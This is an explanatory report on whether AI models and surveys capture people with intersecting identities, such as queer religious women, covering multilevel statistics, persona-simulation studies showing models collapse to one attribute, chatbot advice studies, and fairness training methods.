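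The method sorts people into strata, such as every combination of sex, ethnicity, age and deprivation. Researchers first measure how much of the variation in an outcome lies between strata rather than between individuals in the same stratum. They then add the separate effects of sex, ethnicity and so on to the model. Any remaining variation between strata is interaction.

*Socioeconomic differences in body mass index in Spain* (2018) is typical. Accounting for the separate effects reduced the variance between strata from 2.55 to 0.35, so additive effects explained 86% of it and interactions 14%. Few strata had significant interactions, although one interaction was relatively large.

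Strata also leave most individual differences unexplained. In *Mental Health and the Intersection of Perceived Discrimination and Social Inequalities* (2025), a study of more than 10,000 students in Germany, strata accounted for 7.0% of the variation in depressive symptoms, 8.3% in cognitive stress and 6.1% in exhaustion. The rest was between students in the same stratum.

These studies measure body weight and exhaustion, not opinions, so they are only indirect evidence about what people want from a chatbot. But they involve the same statistical problem. *A tutorial for conducting intersectional multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity* (2024) warns against concluding from good overall figures that there are no interactions. If only one of 384 strata is not additive, the overall figures will barely show it.

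The tutorial also notes that the method "shrinks" its estimates towards what the separate effects predict, most strongly for small strata. This helps keep researchers from mistaking noise for a discovery, but it can also hide a real interaction among people who are rare in the data. The medians from the Pew surveys can hide exceptions too, because a median barely moves if a few groups are very different from the rest.

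### How far do the findings conflict?

The two studies' findings conflict less than they seem to. Homan and colleagues found particular groups whose views departed from the additive pattern, while Rennard and Xypolopoulos described what is typical across thousands of groups and questions. East Asian women's views on chatbot safety could be an exception even if most groups' views are additive on most subjects.

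The sizes of the groups matter as well. If a survey measures the larger groups precisely, nearly all the uncertainty about an interaction comes from the intersection itself. For a yes-or-no question on which opinion is evenly split, the 95% margin of error would be:

| People in the intersection | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| 9 (White men or Asian women in DICES-350) | 33 points |
| 20 (minimum for a group in the Pew analysis) | 22 points |
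| 100 (minimum for the Pew additivity test) | 10 points |

Each DICES rater made 350 judgments, but that does little to make up for having so few raters. Small rating studies can therefore easily produce striking interactions that a new sample would not repeat. The Pew analysis is much less prone to this problem, but its minimum of 100 respondents per intersection excludes the smallest intersections, whose views developers most need to predict.

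One way to check the rating studies is to see whether the same intersections stand out in both DICES-350 and DIVE:

| GAI | DICES-350 (conversations) | DIVE (images) |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 1.26 | 1.02 |
| White women | 0.75 | 1.14 |
| Black women | 1.13 | 1.12 |
| Latina women | 1.20 | 1.03 |
| Asian women | 0.54 | 1.05 (East Asian), 1.15 (South Asian) |

Only Black women have nearly the same score in DICES and DIVE. White women went from one of the least cohesive groups in DICES to one of the most cohesive in DIVE, and Asian women from far below 1 to above it. Some of these changes may be real, since the tasks were different and DIVE also recruited in Britain. But a developer who used the DICES results to decide which intersections to prioritise for an image model would have chosen badly.

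Whether an interaction exists can depend on the scale of measurement. Suppose 10% of a population calls something unsafe, compared with 20% of each of two groups. Adding the two ten-point differences to the population's 10% predicts 30% for people in both groups. Adding the differences on the log-odds scale, which many statistical models use, predicts 36%. If the true figure is 36%, there is a six-point interaction on the percentage scale and none on the log-odds scale. Rennard and Xypolopoulos added percentages, while Homan and colleagues used a scale that behaves much like log-odds. The choice makes little difference when departures are small, as they usually were in the Pew data, but it can matter when they are large.

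Averaging over many questions can also hide a large effect on a few of them. Black and White raters were 34 points apart on the lynching conversation, yet race had no clear effect across all 1,340 conversations. Interactions may also be concentrated on a few questions, where two parts of someone's life push them toward different answers. Few questions about crime or research funding create that kind of conflict.

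The additive forecast seems a good first guess for common combinations of attributes and ordinary survey questions. The Pew evidence for it is far larger than the evidence against it from the rating studies. But it would be a mistake to rely on it for a small group with a problem that neither of its parent groups has.

### Similar questions from different people

Another way to look for differences is to compare what people ask. Kirk and colleagues compared the opening messages of PRISM's conversations and found 273 clusters in which different people wrote messages with nearly the same meaning. In 84% of the clusters, these people were at least as varied in gender, age, ethnicity, religion and region as expected of a random group of that size.

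Identity somewhat influenced which topics participants chose. Of 638 possible links between a demographic group and a topic, 73 were significant at the 1% level, when chance alone would produce about six. Non-binary participants, for example, wrote three times their share of the messages about gender and LGBTQ+ identity. But this analysis estimated the effect of each attribute separately, so it can't show whether people at any intersection had interests that their separate attributes don't predict.

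People who ask similar questions don't necessarily want similar answers. Half of those who asked PRISM's models whether God exists were religious and half were not. Kirk and colleagues found that even people who opened with the same words varied a good deal in how they scored the answers. However, the researchers tested only the opening messages, and some of the largest clusters of messages were just greetings. A queer believer and a straight atheist could both begin by asking how to break difficult news to their family, and their differences might not appear until several messages later.

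### The case that these studies leave out

None of this research tests whether queer religious women hold views that their separate groups fail to predict. The Pew analysis included religion but not sexual orientation. Homan and colleagues asked raters about their sexual orientation but not their religion, and left sexual orientation out of their models. DIVE used neither religion nor sexual orientation to define its cells.

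Even with sexual orientation added, the Pew analysis would have had too few queer women of a minority religion to test whether their views were additive. At the shares assumed in the earlier sample-size calculation, the largest of the 15 waves would have included only about 17 queer women from a religion that 5% of the population follows. That is too few to count as a group, and the additivity test needed 100.

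## What does a model do when it is told several of a person's identities?

A woman who tells a chatbot that she is both queer and devout gives it information that an average for either group alone doesn't contain. This helps her only if the model uses both facts together. Rennard and Xypolopoulos found that, at most intersections, people's real opinions are close to the sum of each identity's separate effect. They also ran a version of this test on eight language models.

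Each model had to divide 1,000 imaginary people with certain attributes among the possible answers to a Pew survey question, and the result was compared with real people's answers. Simulated respondents like these appeal to social scientists who study rare groups, because one large Pew survey may include only about thirty Black Republicans, while a model can simulate a thousand.

### Tracing identities through a model's errors

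A model's answers for Catholic women don't reveal by themselves whether it used both attributes. Its mistakes can, because a model tends to make similar mistakes about a group whenever the prompt mentions that group. Here is an invented example with three possible answers:

| Error in percentage points | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | +10 | −10 | 0 |
| Catholics | 0 | +10 | −10 |
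| Catholic women, if both attributes count | +10 | 0 | −10 |
| Catholic women, as the model simulates them | +9 | −8 | −1 |

If both attributes influenced the answers for Catholic women, the errors for this group should resemble the sum of the errors for women and the errors for Catholics, shown in the third row. The simulated errors in the last row look much more like the errors for women alone. Cosine similarity is 1 when two sets of errors have the same pattern and 0 when they are unrelated. It is 0.99 between the last row and the errors for women, but only 0.59 between the last row and the sum. The model apparently simulated women and ignored that they are Catholic.

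Rennard and Xypolopoulos ran this contest for every pair of attributes on every question, setting the sum against whichever single attribute fitted better. The single attribute won at least three-quarters of the time in every model:

| Model | Two attributes: one attribute fits better than the sum | Collapse index | Three attributes: the full sum fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 79.1% | 0.90 | 8.9% |
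| Claude Sonnet 5 | 77.8% | 0.83 | 8.6% |
| GPT-4o | 77.6% | 0.86 | not tested |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 77.9% | 0.85 | 8.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.4% | 0.86 | 7.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 81.2% | 0.90 | 8.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 75.3% | 0.84 | 9.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.3% | 0.95 | 10.0% |

The percentages for two attributes are hard to interpret without a reference point, because the comparison favors single attributes, which get two chances to win while the sum gets only one. Also, if a model's errors for women and for Catholics happen to be alike, random variation between runs decides the winner.

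The researchers measured the tilt by running the contest on artificial data where they knew the right answer. They took GPT-4o-mini's real errors for single attributes, added them together, and mixed in random variation copied from repeated runs of the same prompts. Even though both attributes counted fully in these data, a single attribute won 40.3% of the contests. They then built data in which only one attribute counted, and a single attribute won 84.3%. GPT-4o-mini's actual 78.4% lies close to the upper figure:

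collapse index = (78.4 − 40.3) / (84.3 − 40.3) = 0.87

An index of 0 would mean that the model combines the attributes perfectly, and an index of 1 that it uses only one of them. The table's figures differ slightly because they use each model's own random variation.

The errors for women and for Catholics both include whatever the model gets wrong about Americans in general, so adding them counts that part twice. This is a serious concern, since the models' errors for an "average American" were nearly as large as their errors for pairs. Rennard and Xypolopoulos therefore repeated the contest with the general error subtracted once from the sum, just as the additive rule subtracts the population's baseline. The index still ranged from 0.80 to 0.95. They also compared GPT-4o-mini with people by measuring how far each group's answers departed from the average. As the previous section described,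 real pairs came close to the score that perfect addition would produce. For the model's simulated pairs, the sum fitted better in only 9.3% of contests, whereas perfect addition would have produced 29.7%.

The contest can't distinguish a model that ignores the second attribute from one that gives it very little weight, so "collapse" can mean either. In a separate calculation of the weights, the two attributes together had about as much weight as one would on its own, and the dominant attribute typically accounted for 88% of that.

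When a persona had three attributes, the sum of all three explained the models' errors best in no more than 10% of cases. That figure would have been 67.2% if the models had combined all three perfectly, and 6.6% if they had combined none. Usually a pair of attributes explained the errors best, and in about a third of cases a single one did. A model told to answer as a Hispanic Catholic woman would therefore tend to answer as if it had been told only one or two of those attributes. For GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, the two models from 2026, the three-attribute test covered only age, gender, race and income, on two of the 15 surveys, so it doesn't show how they handle religion as a third attribute.

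### Prompts that did not help

Telling GPT-4o-mini to consider both identities made almost no difference. A single attribute won 79.4% of contests without the instruction and 79.5% with it. Asking the model to reason step by step gave 79.0%. For Claude Haiku 4.5, both instructions seemed to make things worse. The share rose from 79.7% to 83.1% with the first and 85.5% with the second.

The researchers also had models play one imaginary person at a time instead of estimating percentages for a thousand, and with some models they read the probability of each answer directly. The single attribute still won between 75% and 83% of contests. When they reversed the order of the attributes in the prompt, the dominant attribute stayed the same in 76% of cases for Gemma-2-9B and 88% for Claude Haiku 4.5, so the models weren't simply following whichever attribute came first.

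These tests used short lists of demographic labels, in English, with questions from American surveys. Rennard and Xypolopoulos acknowledge that models might combine identities better if given richer descriptions, such as a life story or an interview. People who ask a chatbot for advice often explain their situation at some length, so the results may not apply to them.

### Which identities disappear

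A model that could use only one attribute would do best with the one that matters more to real people's answers. The attribute that the models' errors followed was the more important one in 53% to 58% of cases, only slightly above the 50% to 52% expected by chance.

The limited pattern in the models' answers mostly went in the wrong direction. Religion and race usually separate real Americans' answers more than the other attributes do. Compared with how often each attribute mattered more in the real surveys, race prevailed 9.5 percentage points too rarely across the five models with the fullest data, and religion 5 points too rarely. Race prevailed too rarely even in the survey about racial issues. Gender, which makes little difference to most answers, prevailed 12.5 points too often across the same five models.

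The identities that prevailed less often than they should have were minority ones. For GPT-4o-mini, the shortfall was 23 points for being Jewish, 22 for being Hispanic, 21 for being an atheist, and 19 for being Black or Asian. Being White prevailed 16 points too often, and being Protestant or Catholic 4 to 6 points too often. Wu and colleagues' plausibility filter could remove a minority intersection from a simulated population altogether, whereas here the persona remains but its minority identity has little influence on the answers.

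Newer models have not clearly fixed this shortfall. On the same surveys, the shortfall for race was 6.2 points in GPT-5.5 and 8.0 in Claude Sonnet 5, compared with 7.3 in the older models. For religion, it was 1.7 points in GPT-5.5 and 3.1 in Claude Sonnet 5, compared with 3.0 in the older models.

The evidence suggests that the problem starts before raters' preferences shape a model. Llama-3.1-8B already had a 10.8-point shortfall for race when it had only learned to predict text. Training it as an assistant changed that shortfall by less than a point, and the 5.3-point shortfall for religion changed just as little. Mistral-7B gave similar results. A more representative pool of raters would therefore probably not have prevented the problem in these two open models. However, the comparison could have missed a small effect, and nobody outside the companies can repeat it on closed models such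 as GPT-5.5.

### Why combining identities better would not yet improve accuracy

These failures currently reduce accuracy very little, because the models are so often wrong about single groups. When GPT-4o-mini simulated people with two attributes, about 23.8% of the simulated respondents would have had to change their answers to match those of real people. Rennard and Xypolopoulos replaced these simulations with the additive rule, applied to the model's own answers for each attribute separately. The error rose slightly, to 24.7%, which is about four times the error the same rule produces from real people's answers.

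So the rule works well when its inputs are accurate, but the model's inputs are not. GPT-4o-mini shifted high earners' answers about worrying over money in the right direction, but two and a half times too far. It gave Hispanic people the same answers about worrying over jobs as the average American, although 23% of Hispanic people would have had to change their real answers to match the average American's. Some of the error may not be the models' fault, because the prompts didn't mention a year and opinions may have changed since the surveys.

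Models are becoming more accurate for single groups. GPT-5.5's error was more than a third lower than GPT-4o-mini's on the same surveys, but it relied on one attribute just as often. If accuracy for single groups keeps improving, the failure to combine them will account for a larger share of the remaining error.

### Are unusual combinations harder?

Earlier research suggested that models do worst with people whose opinions are unusual for their group. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation*, Liu, Diab and Fried (2024) gave seven models personas made up of one demographic label and one opinion. Some were "congruous", such as a liberal who wants a path to citizenship for undocumented immigrants. In the "incongruous" ones, the label makes the opinion less likely, as with a liberal who supports more military spending. Such people are common. In one Pew survey,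 44.5% of those who called themselves liberal or conservative held at least one of the ten beliefs most typical of the other side.

The models wrote statements that each persona might make, and GPT-4 judged whether each statement supported the assigned opinion or its opposite. On average, success was 9.7 percentage points lower for incongruous personas:

| Share of statements supporting the assigned opinion | Congruous | Incongruous |
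|---|---|---|
| Political personas | 92.5% | 75.9% |
| Racial personas | 89.1% | 81.2% |
| Gender personas | 82.8% | 78.1% |

GPT-3.5, the strongest model in the test, had almost no trouble with the racial and gender personas, but its score fell from 100% to 83.5% on the political ones. Models sometimes generated arguments for the stereotypical opinion even when the prompt specified the opposite.

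Rennard and Xypolopoulos found no such penalty for rare combinations, and argue that one can arise from small samples. A survey with few Republican atheists gives only a rough estimate of what Republican atheists think, so even a perfect simulation would appear to be wrong about them. If *n* people answer a question and a share *p* truly prefers each option, the expected size of this false error is roughly

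½ × √(2 / π*n*) × Σ √(*p*(1 − *p*)), summed over the options

For four equally popular options, sampling error alone is about 15% with 20 respondents and 7% with 100. GPT-4o-mini's error for Republican atheists was 27.7%, but the researchers attribute 9.9 points of that to the small sample. The remaining error is lower than for a typical combination. Before this correction, their data showed larger errors for rare combinations.

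That is a good reason to distrust comparisons between models and tiny survey groups, but it doesn't explain the earlier result. Liu and colleagues used survey data only to choose which opinions were unusual, then used GPT-4 to compare each statement with the opinion in the prompt. Sampling error in the survey could have put an opinion in the wrong category, but it couldn't have made a model's statements contradict the opinion in its prompt.

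The two studies also set different tasks. Rennard and Xypolopoulos asked models to work out what a rare group thinks, whereas Liu and colleagues told models the opinion and checked whether they would express it. The second task resembles the case of a queer woman who says she intends to stay in her faith. She has already told the model the unexpected part, and the risk is that it replies as if she hadn't. Liu and colleagues' results are weak evidence about what current models do with two identities, because the models they tested are now old and their personas combined a label with an opinion.

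### Mentioning an identity and understanding it

Open-ended writing shows a different problem, in which a model gives a person's identities too much weight. *Protected group bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models* (2024) lists jobs that a model suggested for various people. For a "gay Muslim woman", the model suggested an LGBTQ+ advocate or diversity trainer, a diversity consultant, a social worker helping marginalised communities, an advocate for LGBTQ+ Muslims, and a women's rights advocate for Muslim women. For a "straight Christian man", it suggested an accountant, an IT specialist, a software engineer or a teacher. The model evidently used all three of the woman's identities, but it suggested no jobs unrelated to them, such as accountant.

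Lutz, Sen and colleagues studied this kind of stereotyping in five open models in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025). They had the models describe themselves as people from 15 groups, one for each combination of five ethnicities and three genders. Then they looked for words that were unusually common in a group's descriptions compared with those of white people and men. For Asian women these included "petite" and "delicate", for Black women "resilience" and "strength", and for Middle Eastern men "faith" and "hospitality". Descriptions of non-binary, Hispanic and Middle Eastern people contained more of these words and were less varied than the others.

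Models stereotyped less when the prompt implied an identity through a title and surname, such as "Ms. Garcia", or presented the person's attributes as answers in an interview. In the most extreme case, OLMo-2-32B wrote 99% of its Hispanic self-descriptions in a language other than English when the prompt asked it to think of someone such as "a Hispanic woman", but none when the prompt used the interview format. Surnames are an unreliable signal of identity, though, and models sometimes took names common among Black Americans to be French.

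A model can stereotype a group heavily in one task without representing it poorly in another. When Lutz and colleagues gave models survey questions, the best model's answers matched real people's more closely for Hispanic personas than for White personas. A model that keeps mentioning someone's heritage also may not take it into account when predicting that person's opinion.

Researchers disagree about whether models also understate the disagreement within a group. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025) warned that models "flatten" identity groups and, according to Lutz and colleagues, found that models' responses were more alike than people's. Rennard and Xypolopoulos found that groups simulated by GPT-4o-mini, the only model they checked, disagreed among themselves more than real groups did, although about half of the excess came from options for refusing to answer. They conclude that models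 blur the differences between groups but don't make members of a group too similar.

This conclusion probably depends on how the model is asked. GPT-4o-mini had to distribute 1,000 people across the answers, which may encourage it to spread them cautiously. Lutz and colleagues instead measured the probability that models gave each answer when playing one person. In 88% of cases, Llama-3.3-70B put more than 99.9% on a single answer. It was good at picking the group's majority opinion, but overall it matched real people's answers less well than random guessing would have. This result is more relevant to chatbot users, who normally get one answer rather than a table of percentages. The same thing happens when a developer keeps only the most common answer, although here nobody chose to do so.

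### Bias that single-attribute tests miss

Tests for bias usually change one attribute at a time, which can make a model look fairer than it is. *HInter* (2025) describes a tool that changes several attributes in a text and checks whether a model's prediction changes too. The tool found cases where GPT-3.5 judged the sentiment of a film review differently after such a change, a bias that single-attribute tests had missed. Testing this way requires many more tests because there are so many combinations of attributes.

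*Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) tested six newer models on BBQ, a set of questions designed to reveal social stereotypes. Gaps between subgroups on the fairness measures were sometimes small, but outcomes could still be spread unevenly across combinations of identities.

A single score may not describe a model's bias toward people with a given combination of identities. Yanaka, He and colleagues (2025), in *Intersectional Bias in Japanese Large Language Models from a Contextualized Perspective*, tested GPT-4o and Swallow, a Japanese model, and found that biased answers about the same combination of attributes varied with the situation in the question. For example, a model could treat older immigrant women fairly in a question about work but unfairly in one about housing.

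### Training models to keep the unexpected part

Chu, Pong and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement*, tried to train models to represent people whose opinions don't fit their background. Their method, QuirkyMind, compresses a person's background into a summary that the model keeps throughout a conversation. During simulated dialogues, training moves the summary towards the answers the person gave and away from the alternatives. A second step teaches the model to put those answers into words.

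On questions from Pew surveys, average accuracy for three small open models rose from about 28% to between 38% and 41%. The gains varied greatly by topic:

| Accuracy, before and after | Llama | Qwen | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 13.8% → 48.4% | 13.8% → 30.8% | 13.8% → 47.2% |
| Religion | 19.2% → 18.5% | 12.3% → 17.8% | 14.7% → 17.8% |

Chu and colleagues write that the gains were largest in areas such as religion and politics, but their figures support this only for politics. Religion had the smallest average gain of the seven topics, and all three models were least accurate on it after training, so a devout person with unexpected opinions about religion would have gained little from this method. The political gains also call for some caution, because Qwen's result varied widely between runs and all three models began with exactly the same score, which suggests that they were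 giving the same stock answers.

### When a user mentions religion

Survey questions are a poor substitute for what most people ask chatbots. The closest thing to a controlled experiment on advice is *Exploring LGBTQ+ Bias in Generative AI Answers* (Vicsek, Vancsó and colleagues, 2024), which tested ChatGPT 3.5 and Google's Bard in February 2024. Both models are long out of date, so the results are now only of historical interest.

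They wrote eight hostile statements, such as "I am of the view that being gay is a sin", and submitted each one with no background or with one added fact about the user's country or religion. They repeated every version ten times with each chatbot, which gave 800 replies. Then they measured how much of the text supported LGBTQ+ people in the chatbot's own voice:

| User's stated background | ChatGPT 3.5 | Bard |
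|---|---|---|
| None | 14% | 54% |
| Lives in Russia | 11% | 54% |
| Lives in Saudi Arabia | 9% | 53% |
| Orthodox Christian | 8% | 28% |
| Conservative Muslim | 8% | 28% |

Mentioning a religion roughly halved the support from both chatbots, while mentioning a country made little difference to Bard. Bard's human rights arguments fell from 20% of its text to about 5% for religious users but rose slightly for users in Russia and Saudi Arabia. Neutral information mostly replaced the support. Neither chatbot became openly hostile, and endorsements of anti-gay opinions stayed below 2% of the text.

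Vicsek and colleagues worry that adapting to a user's culture can disadvantage minorities within that culture. A month before their test, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that future versions of its models would probably adapt more to users' values and countries, including to some views about gay people that he doesn't share.

But the imagined user was always hostile to gay people, and the experiment never gave a chatbot two facts about a user's background at once. It therefore can't show how the chatbots would have treated a gay believer. The same sentence about religion could mean something quite different coming from her. A chatbot that reacted to her religion alone would have given her less support because of what other members of her faith tend to think, but one that also took account of her being gay might not have.

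In *The Colorful Future of LLMs*, Lissak, Calderon and colleagues (2024) examined how chatbots answered queer teenagers, using posts from a Reddit forum and some cases of their own. In one case, a girl mentioned that she was an ultra-Orthodox Jew, and ChatGPT suggested talking to "a trusted rabbi, counselor, or religious leader" with experience of such questions. Lissak and colleagues point out that religious leaders in her community might recommend conversion therapy, which research links to depression and suicide.

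This is an interaction, as defined earlier. It is reasonable to advise many religious teenagers to talk to a rabbi and many queer teenagers to confide in a trusted adult, but the combined advice could be dangerous for someone who is both. ChatGPT used both of her identities in its reply but missed this danger. In another case, a boy in Afghanistan asked whether to tell his school friends about his orientation, and ChatGPT didn't mention that the country has the death penalty for it.

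These were individual examples from an early model. The same researchers found that chatbots' replies were often generic but generally supportive, and did better on most of the study's measures than the most popular human comments on Reddit. Adding detailed guidance to the prompt improved the replies. The paper also quotes a 13-year-old who was bisexual and Christian, had nobody else to talk to, and found it "liberating" to tell ChatGPT.

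### What 2026 models do with a believer's question

No known test of a 2025 or 2026 model involves a user who is both queer and religious. Research on newer models has looked at religious people and LGBTQ+ people separately.

By default, models now seem to bring up religion less than people would like. *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (2026) compared models' answers to everyday ethical questions with what people expected. Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* (2026) reports that people considered religion relevant to answers about grief 59% of the time, while models mentioned it 16% of the time. For questions about family, parenting and forgiveness, the figures were 55% and 10%. So a queer believer who doesn't mention her faith will probably get secular advice.

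If she does mention it, the advice may change a lot. *JaleesBench* (Kadous and Olsen, 2026) gave eight AI systems 140 dilemmas, such as how to deal with a colleague who takes credit for one's work. After the first reply, the user pushed back, for instance by asking to "skip the religious stuff". Two other models scored the advice from −1 to +1 according to a thirteenth-century collection of Islamic teachings on virtue. When the prompt added that the user was a practising Muslim, GPT-5.5's average score after the pushback rose from 0.28 to 0.73, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 0.23 to 0.65. A one-page guide to good companionship raised them further, to 0.87 and 0.84.

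One sentence about religion had a large effect on advice, even though religion was among the attributes models tended to drop from survey personas. This may be because *JaleesBench* stated no second identity to compete with it. A model with a high score still might not serve a queer Muslim woman well. The scoring treats warm approval of something forbidden as the worst kind of answer, so a model could do well by restating orthodox teaching to her when she wanted affirming sources from within her faith.

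*I had nobody to turn to* (2026) surveyed 73 people, 60 of them LGBTQ+, about using chatbots for personal advice. Some LGBTQ+ participants thought chatbots might be less biased against them than the people they knew offline. Even so, LGBTQ+ participants reported using chatbots less often than the other participants across 15 situations involving health and relationships. One reason they gave was concern about sycophancy.

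## Can better sampling and statistics recover small intersections?

A developer who has data from only two or three people at an intersection can recruit more of them, use statistics to estimate the missing data, or change how the model is trained and tested. Each approach helps somewhat, but none helps much without data from a fair number of people at that intersection.

### Recruiting equal numbers for every combination

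A representative sample contains few people from small groups because the population does. Recruiters can instead set a quota for every cell, as DIVE did with about 21 raters in each of its 30 cells. The earlier calculation put the number needed for a 10-point margin of error at 96, so the total is 96 multiplied by the number of categories in each attribute:

| Attributes | Cells | Raters needed |
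|---|---|---|
| Gender (2), generation (3) and ethnicity (5) | 30 | 2,880 |
| Plus religion (6) | 180 | 17,280 |
| Plus queer or not (2) | 360 | 34,560 |
| Plus education (3) | 1,080 | 103,680 |

Real lists of attributes can be longer. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2,592 subgroups for a plausible fairness audit in Europe, before including age. Recruiting 96 raters for each subgroup would mean finding about 249,000 people.

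Setting quotas only for the intersections that matter most greatly reduces the number of raters needed. A developer worried about queer women of a religion with 5% of the population could recruit 96 of them, while a representative sample would need about 57,000 raters to include that many. But recruiters would still have to screen about 57,000 people to find those 96.

Some people won't disclose that they belong to a group. In the survey of AI workers described earlier, Black respondents withheld their sexual orientation about three times as often as white respondents. A woman who hides her sexuality from her congregation has good reason not to disclose it to a study recruiter, and the women who do disclose it may be the ones who have already reconciled it with their faith. Recruiting more women like them would shrink the margin of error but wouldn't correct the bias from missing the others.

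Mistakes also matter more in rare cells. If one in every 1,000 people outside this cell mistakenly ticked boxes that placed them in it, screening 57,000 people would produce 96 real members and about 57 false ones.

Equal quotas also distort the overall average. In the invented faith example, 12.8% of the religion's women want affirming sources, but a sample of 100 straight and 100 queer women would give 45%. Weighting the answers by the true size of each group corrects this, but the 200 women then provide only as much information about the whole religion as 134 chosen at random would.

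### Borrowing information from larger groups

Partial pooling estimates a small cell by mixing its own data with a prediction from larger groups. Statisticians usually do this with multilevel regression, which predicts each cell from its separate attributes and then adjusts the prediction towards the cell's own data. In the simplest case:

estimate = *k* × (cell's own figure) + (1 − *k*) × (prediction)

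*k* = *n* / (*n* + *σ*²/*τ*²)

Here *n* is the number of respondents in the cell, *σ*² is the variance between people in the same cell, and *τ*² is the variance of cells' true figures around their predictions. The cell's own data get more weight if the cell has many respondents, or if cells' true figures vary widely around their predictions.

Suppose 80% of a cell's respondents prefer a particular answer, while the additive prediction is 30%. Let *σ*²/*τ*² be 25, which is about right if opinion within a cell is evenly split and cells typically differ from their predictions by 10 points.

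| Respondents in the cell | Weight on their own answers | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17% | 38% |
| 25 | 50% | 55% |
| 100 | 80% | 70% |
| 400 | 94% | 77% |

It is reasonable to be cautious about five respondents, because four of them could easily agree by chance. If the prediction is 30% and the true figure is 40%, the respondents' answers alone would typically be off by 22 percentage points, and the pooled estimate by only 9. But if the true figure is 80%, the answers alone would typically be off by 18 points and the pooled estimate by 42. At this sample size and prediction, pooling stops helping once the true figure exceeds about 56%.

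The method can also understate the uncertainty in its estimates. With five respondents, its 95% interval would run from about 20% to 56%, which excludes the true figure of 80%. The interval misses because the model assumes that cells seldom lie far from their predictions, and this one is five times as far from its prediction as a typical cell.

The problem is worse when the evidence shows that opinions are usually additive. The regression estimates *τ*² from all the cells together, so if most cells fit their predictions well, *τ*² is small and the estimates for exceptional cells move closer to their predictions. If cells typically lay only 5 points from their predictions, *σ*²/*τ*² would be 100, and even 100 respondents from the distinctive cell would produce an estimate of only 55%. An analyst who expects faith and sexuality to interact can give that combination its own term in the regression,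 or estimate *τ*² separately for questions where the two conflict. Either choice needs data from enough people with that combination.

Poststratification then combines the cell estimates into a figure for the whole population. It multiplies each cell's estimate by the cell's population, adds up the results and divides by the total population. This is useful when a sample has, say, too few older women. But it doesn't improve the estimate for a small cell, and it can make a bad estimate hard to notice. If a cell is 0.168% of the population, as in the earlier calculation, a 42-point error in its estimate moves the national figure by only 0.07 points.

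Poststratification also requires a count of everyone in each cell. Where official statistics don't combine religion with sexual orientation, an analyst has to estimate the counts as well.

### Training for the worst-served group

Developers can also change what the model tries to achieve. MaxMin-RLHF, from Chakraborty and colleagues, trains a single model to do as well as possible for whichever group it currently serves worst:

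1. It starts with several reward models and assigns each rater to the one that best predicts that rater's choices.
2. It retrains each reward model on its assigned raters, and repeats both steps until the groups settle.
3. It finds the group whose reward model gives the language model's answers the lowest average score, adjusts the language model to raise that score, and then checks again which group is lowest.

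The method groups people by their choices, so nobody has to state their religion or sexuality. In principle, it could put queer believers in a group of their own if they rated answers distinctively. But a developer must choose the number of groups in advance, and two or three people among 1,500 would probably end up in a larger group with somewhat similar tastes.

The experiments give stronger evidence that such a method is needed than that it would find a small minority. Chakraborty and colleagues used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of users with conflicting preferences. When the groups were the same size, an ordinary reward model correctly predicted 70% of the second group's choices. When the first group outnumbered the second ten to one, that fell to 42%, which is worse than chance, while accuracy for the majority rose from 67% to 72%.

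MaxMin-RLHF correctly sorted all the simulated users into two sides after four rounds. In one of three tests, its answers beat the original model's 57.5% of the time for one side and 60% for the other, compared with 56% and 52% for a single reward model trained on an equal mix. The gains in the other two tests were smaller. But the users were evenly divided between the two sides, and finding a small group among many is far harder.

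If a developer defines the groups by single attributes instead, protecting the worst-served group may not help an intersection at all. Return to the faith example, where the model can restate orthodox teaching (A), advise leaving (B) or offer affirming sources (C). Suppose it can vary its answers at random, and we score it by how often women get the answer they want:

| Groups on the developer's list | Best mix of answers | Women of the faith | Queer women | Queer believers |
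|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women of the faith, queer women | A 45%, B 55%, C never | 40% | 40% | 10% |
| The same groups plus queer believers | A, B and C one-third each | 33% | 33% | 33% |

When the list has two groups, queer believers never get an affirming answer, even though the result looks perfectly fair. Adding queer believers to the list more than triples their score but lowers each larger group's score by about seven points. Some of that loss occurs because one model has to give everyone the same mix of answers, and a model that knew who was asking could avoid that part.

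*MPO* (2025) also reports that balancing competing objectives can make training unstable and that training several reward models takes a lot of computing power.

Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026), in *APPA*, try to avoid concentrating on one group at a time. Their method keeps a running average, *h*, of how well the model matches each group, on a scale from 0 to 1, and gives each group a weight proportional to

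e^((1 − *h*)/0.1)

A group that trails another by 0.1 gets 2.7 times the other's weight, and no group's weight falls to zero. Each group scores the model's answers using its own data and sends only the scores to the developer. This could reassure people who don't want a company to hold their answers, though each group still needs a model trained on those answers.

APPA improved the worst-served group's score by up to 28% over simple averaging. That figure comes from ranking survey answers by country, with one of the three models tested. For American demographic groups on the same kind of task, the improvement was 2% to 10%, and for two of the three models, focusing entirely on the worst-served group did slightly better than APPA.

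Srewa and colleagues name American groups such as Protestants, men, Republicans and people in the South, each defined by one attribute. APPA's targets were another model's predictions of how each group would answer, so nobody from these groups judged the results. If that model used only one of a person's identities, as the models in the previous section tended to do, APPA would train towards the wrong target even if its list included an intersection.

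### Searching for groups that the list leaves out

A method that protects the worst-served group can't help if every group on its list looks fine, as with the imaginary program that approved each race and each gender equally often but rejected all Black women. Kearns and colleagues call this "fairness gerrymandering", and it can happen without anyone intending it. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reports that in a later study by Kearns and colleagues, common methods for making classifiers fair often passed checks on single attributes while failing intersections. (A classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories, such as approving or refusing a loan.)

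Kearns and colleagues' remedy is to audit every subgroup that the recorded attributes can define. For each subgroup, an auditor calculates

(subgroup's share of the population) × (gap between its approval rate and the overall rate)

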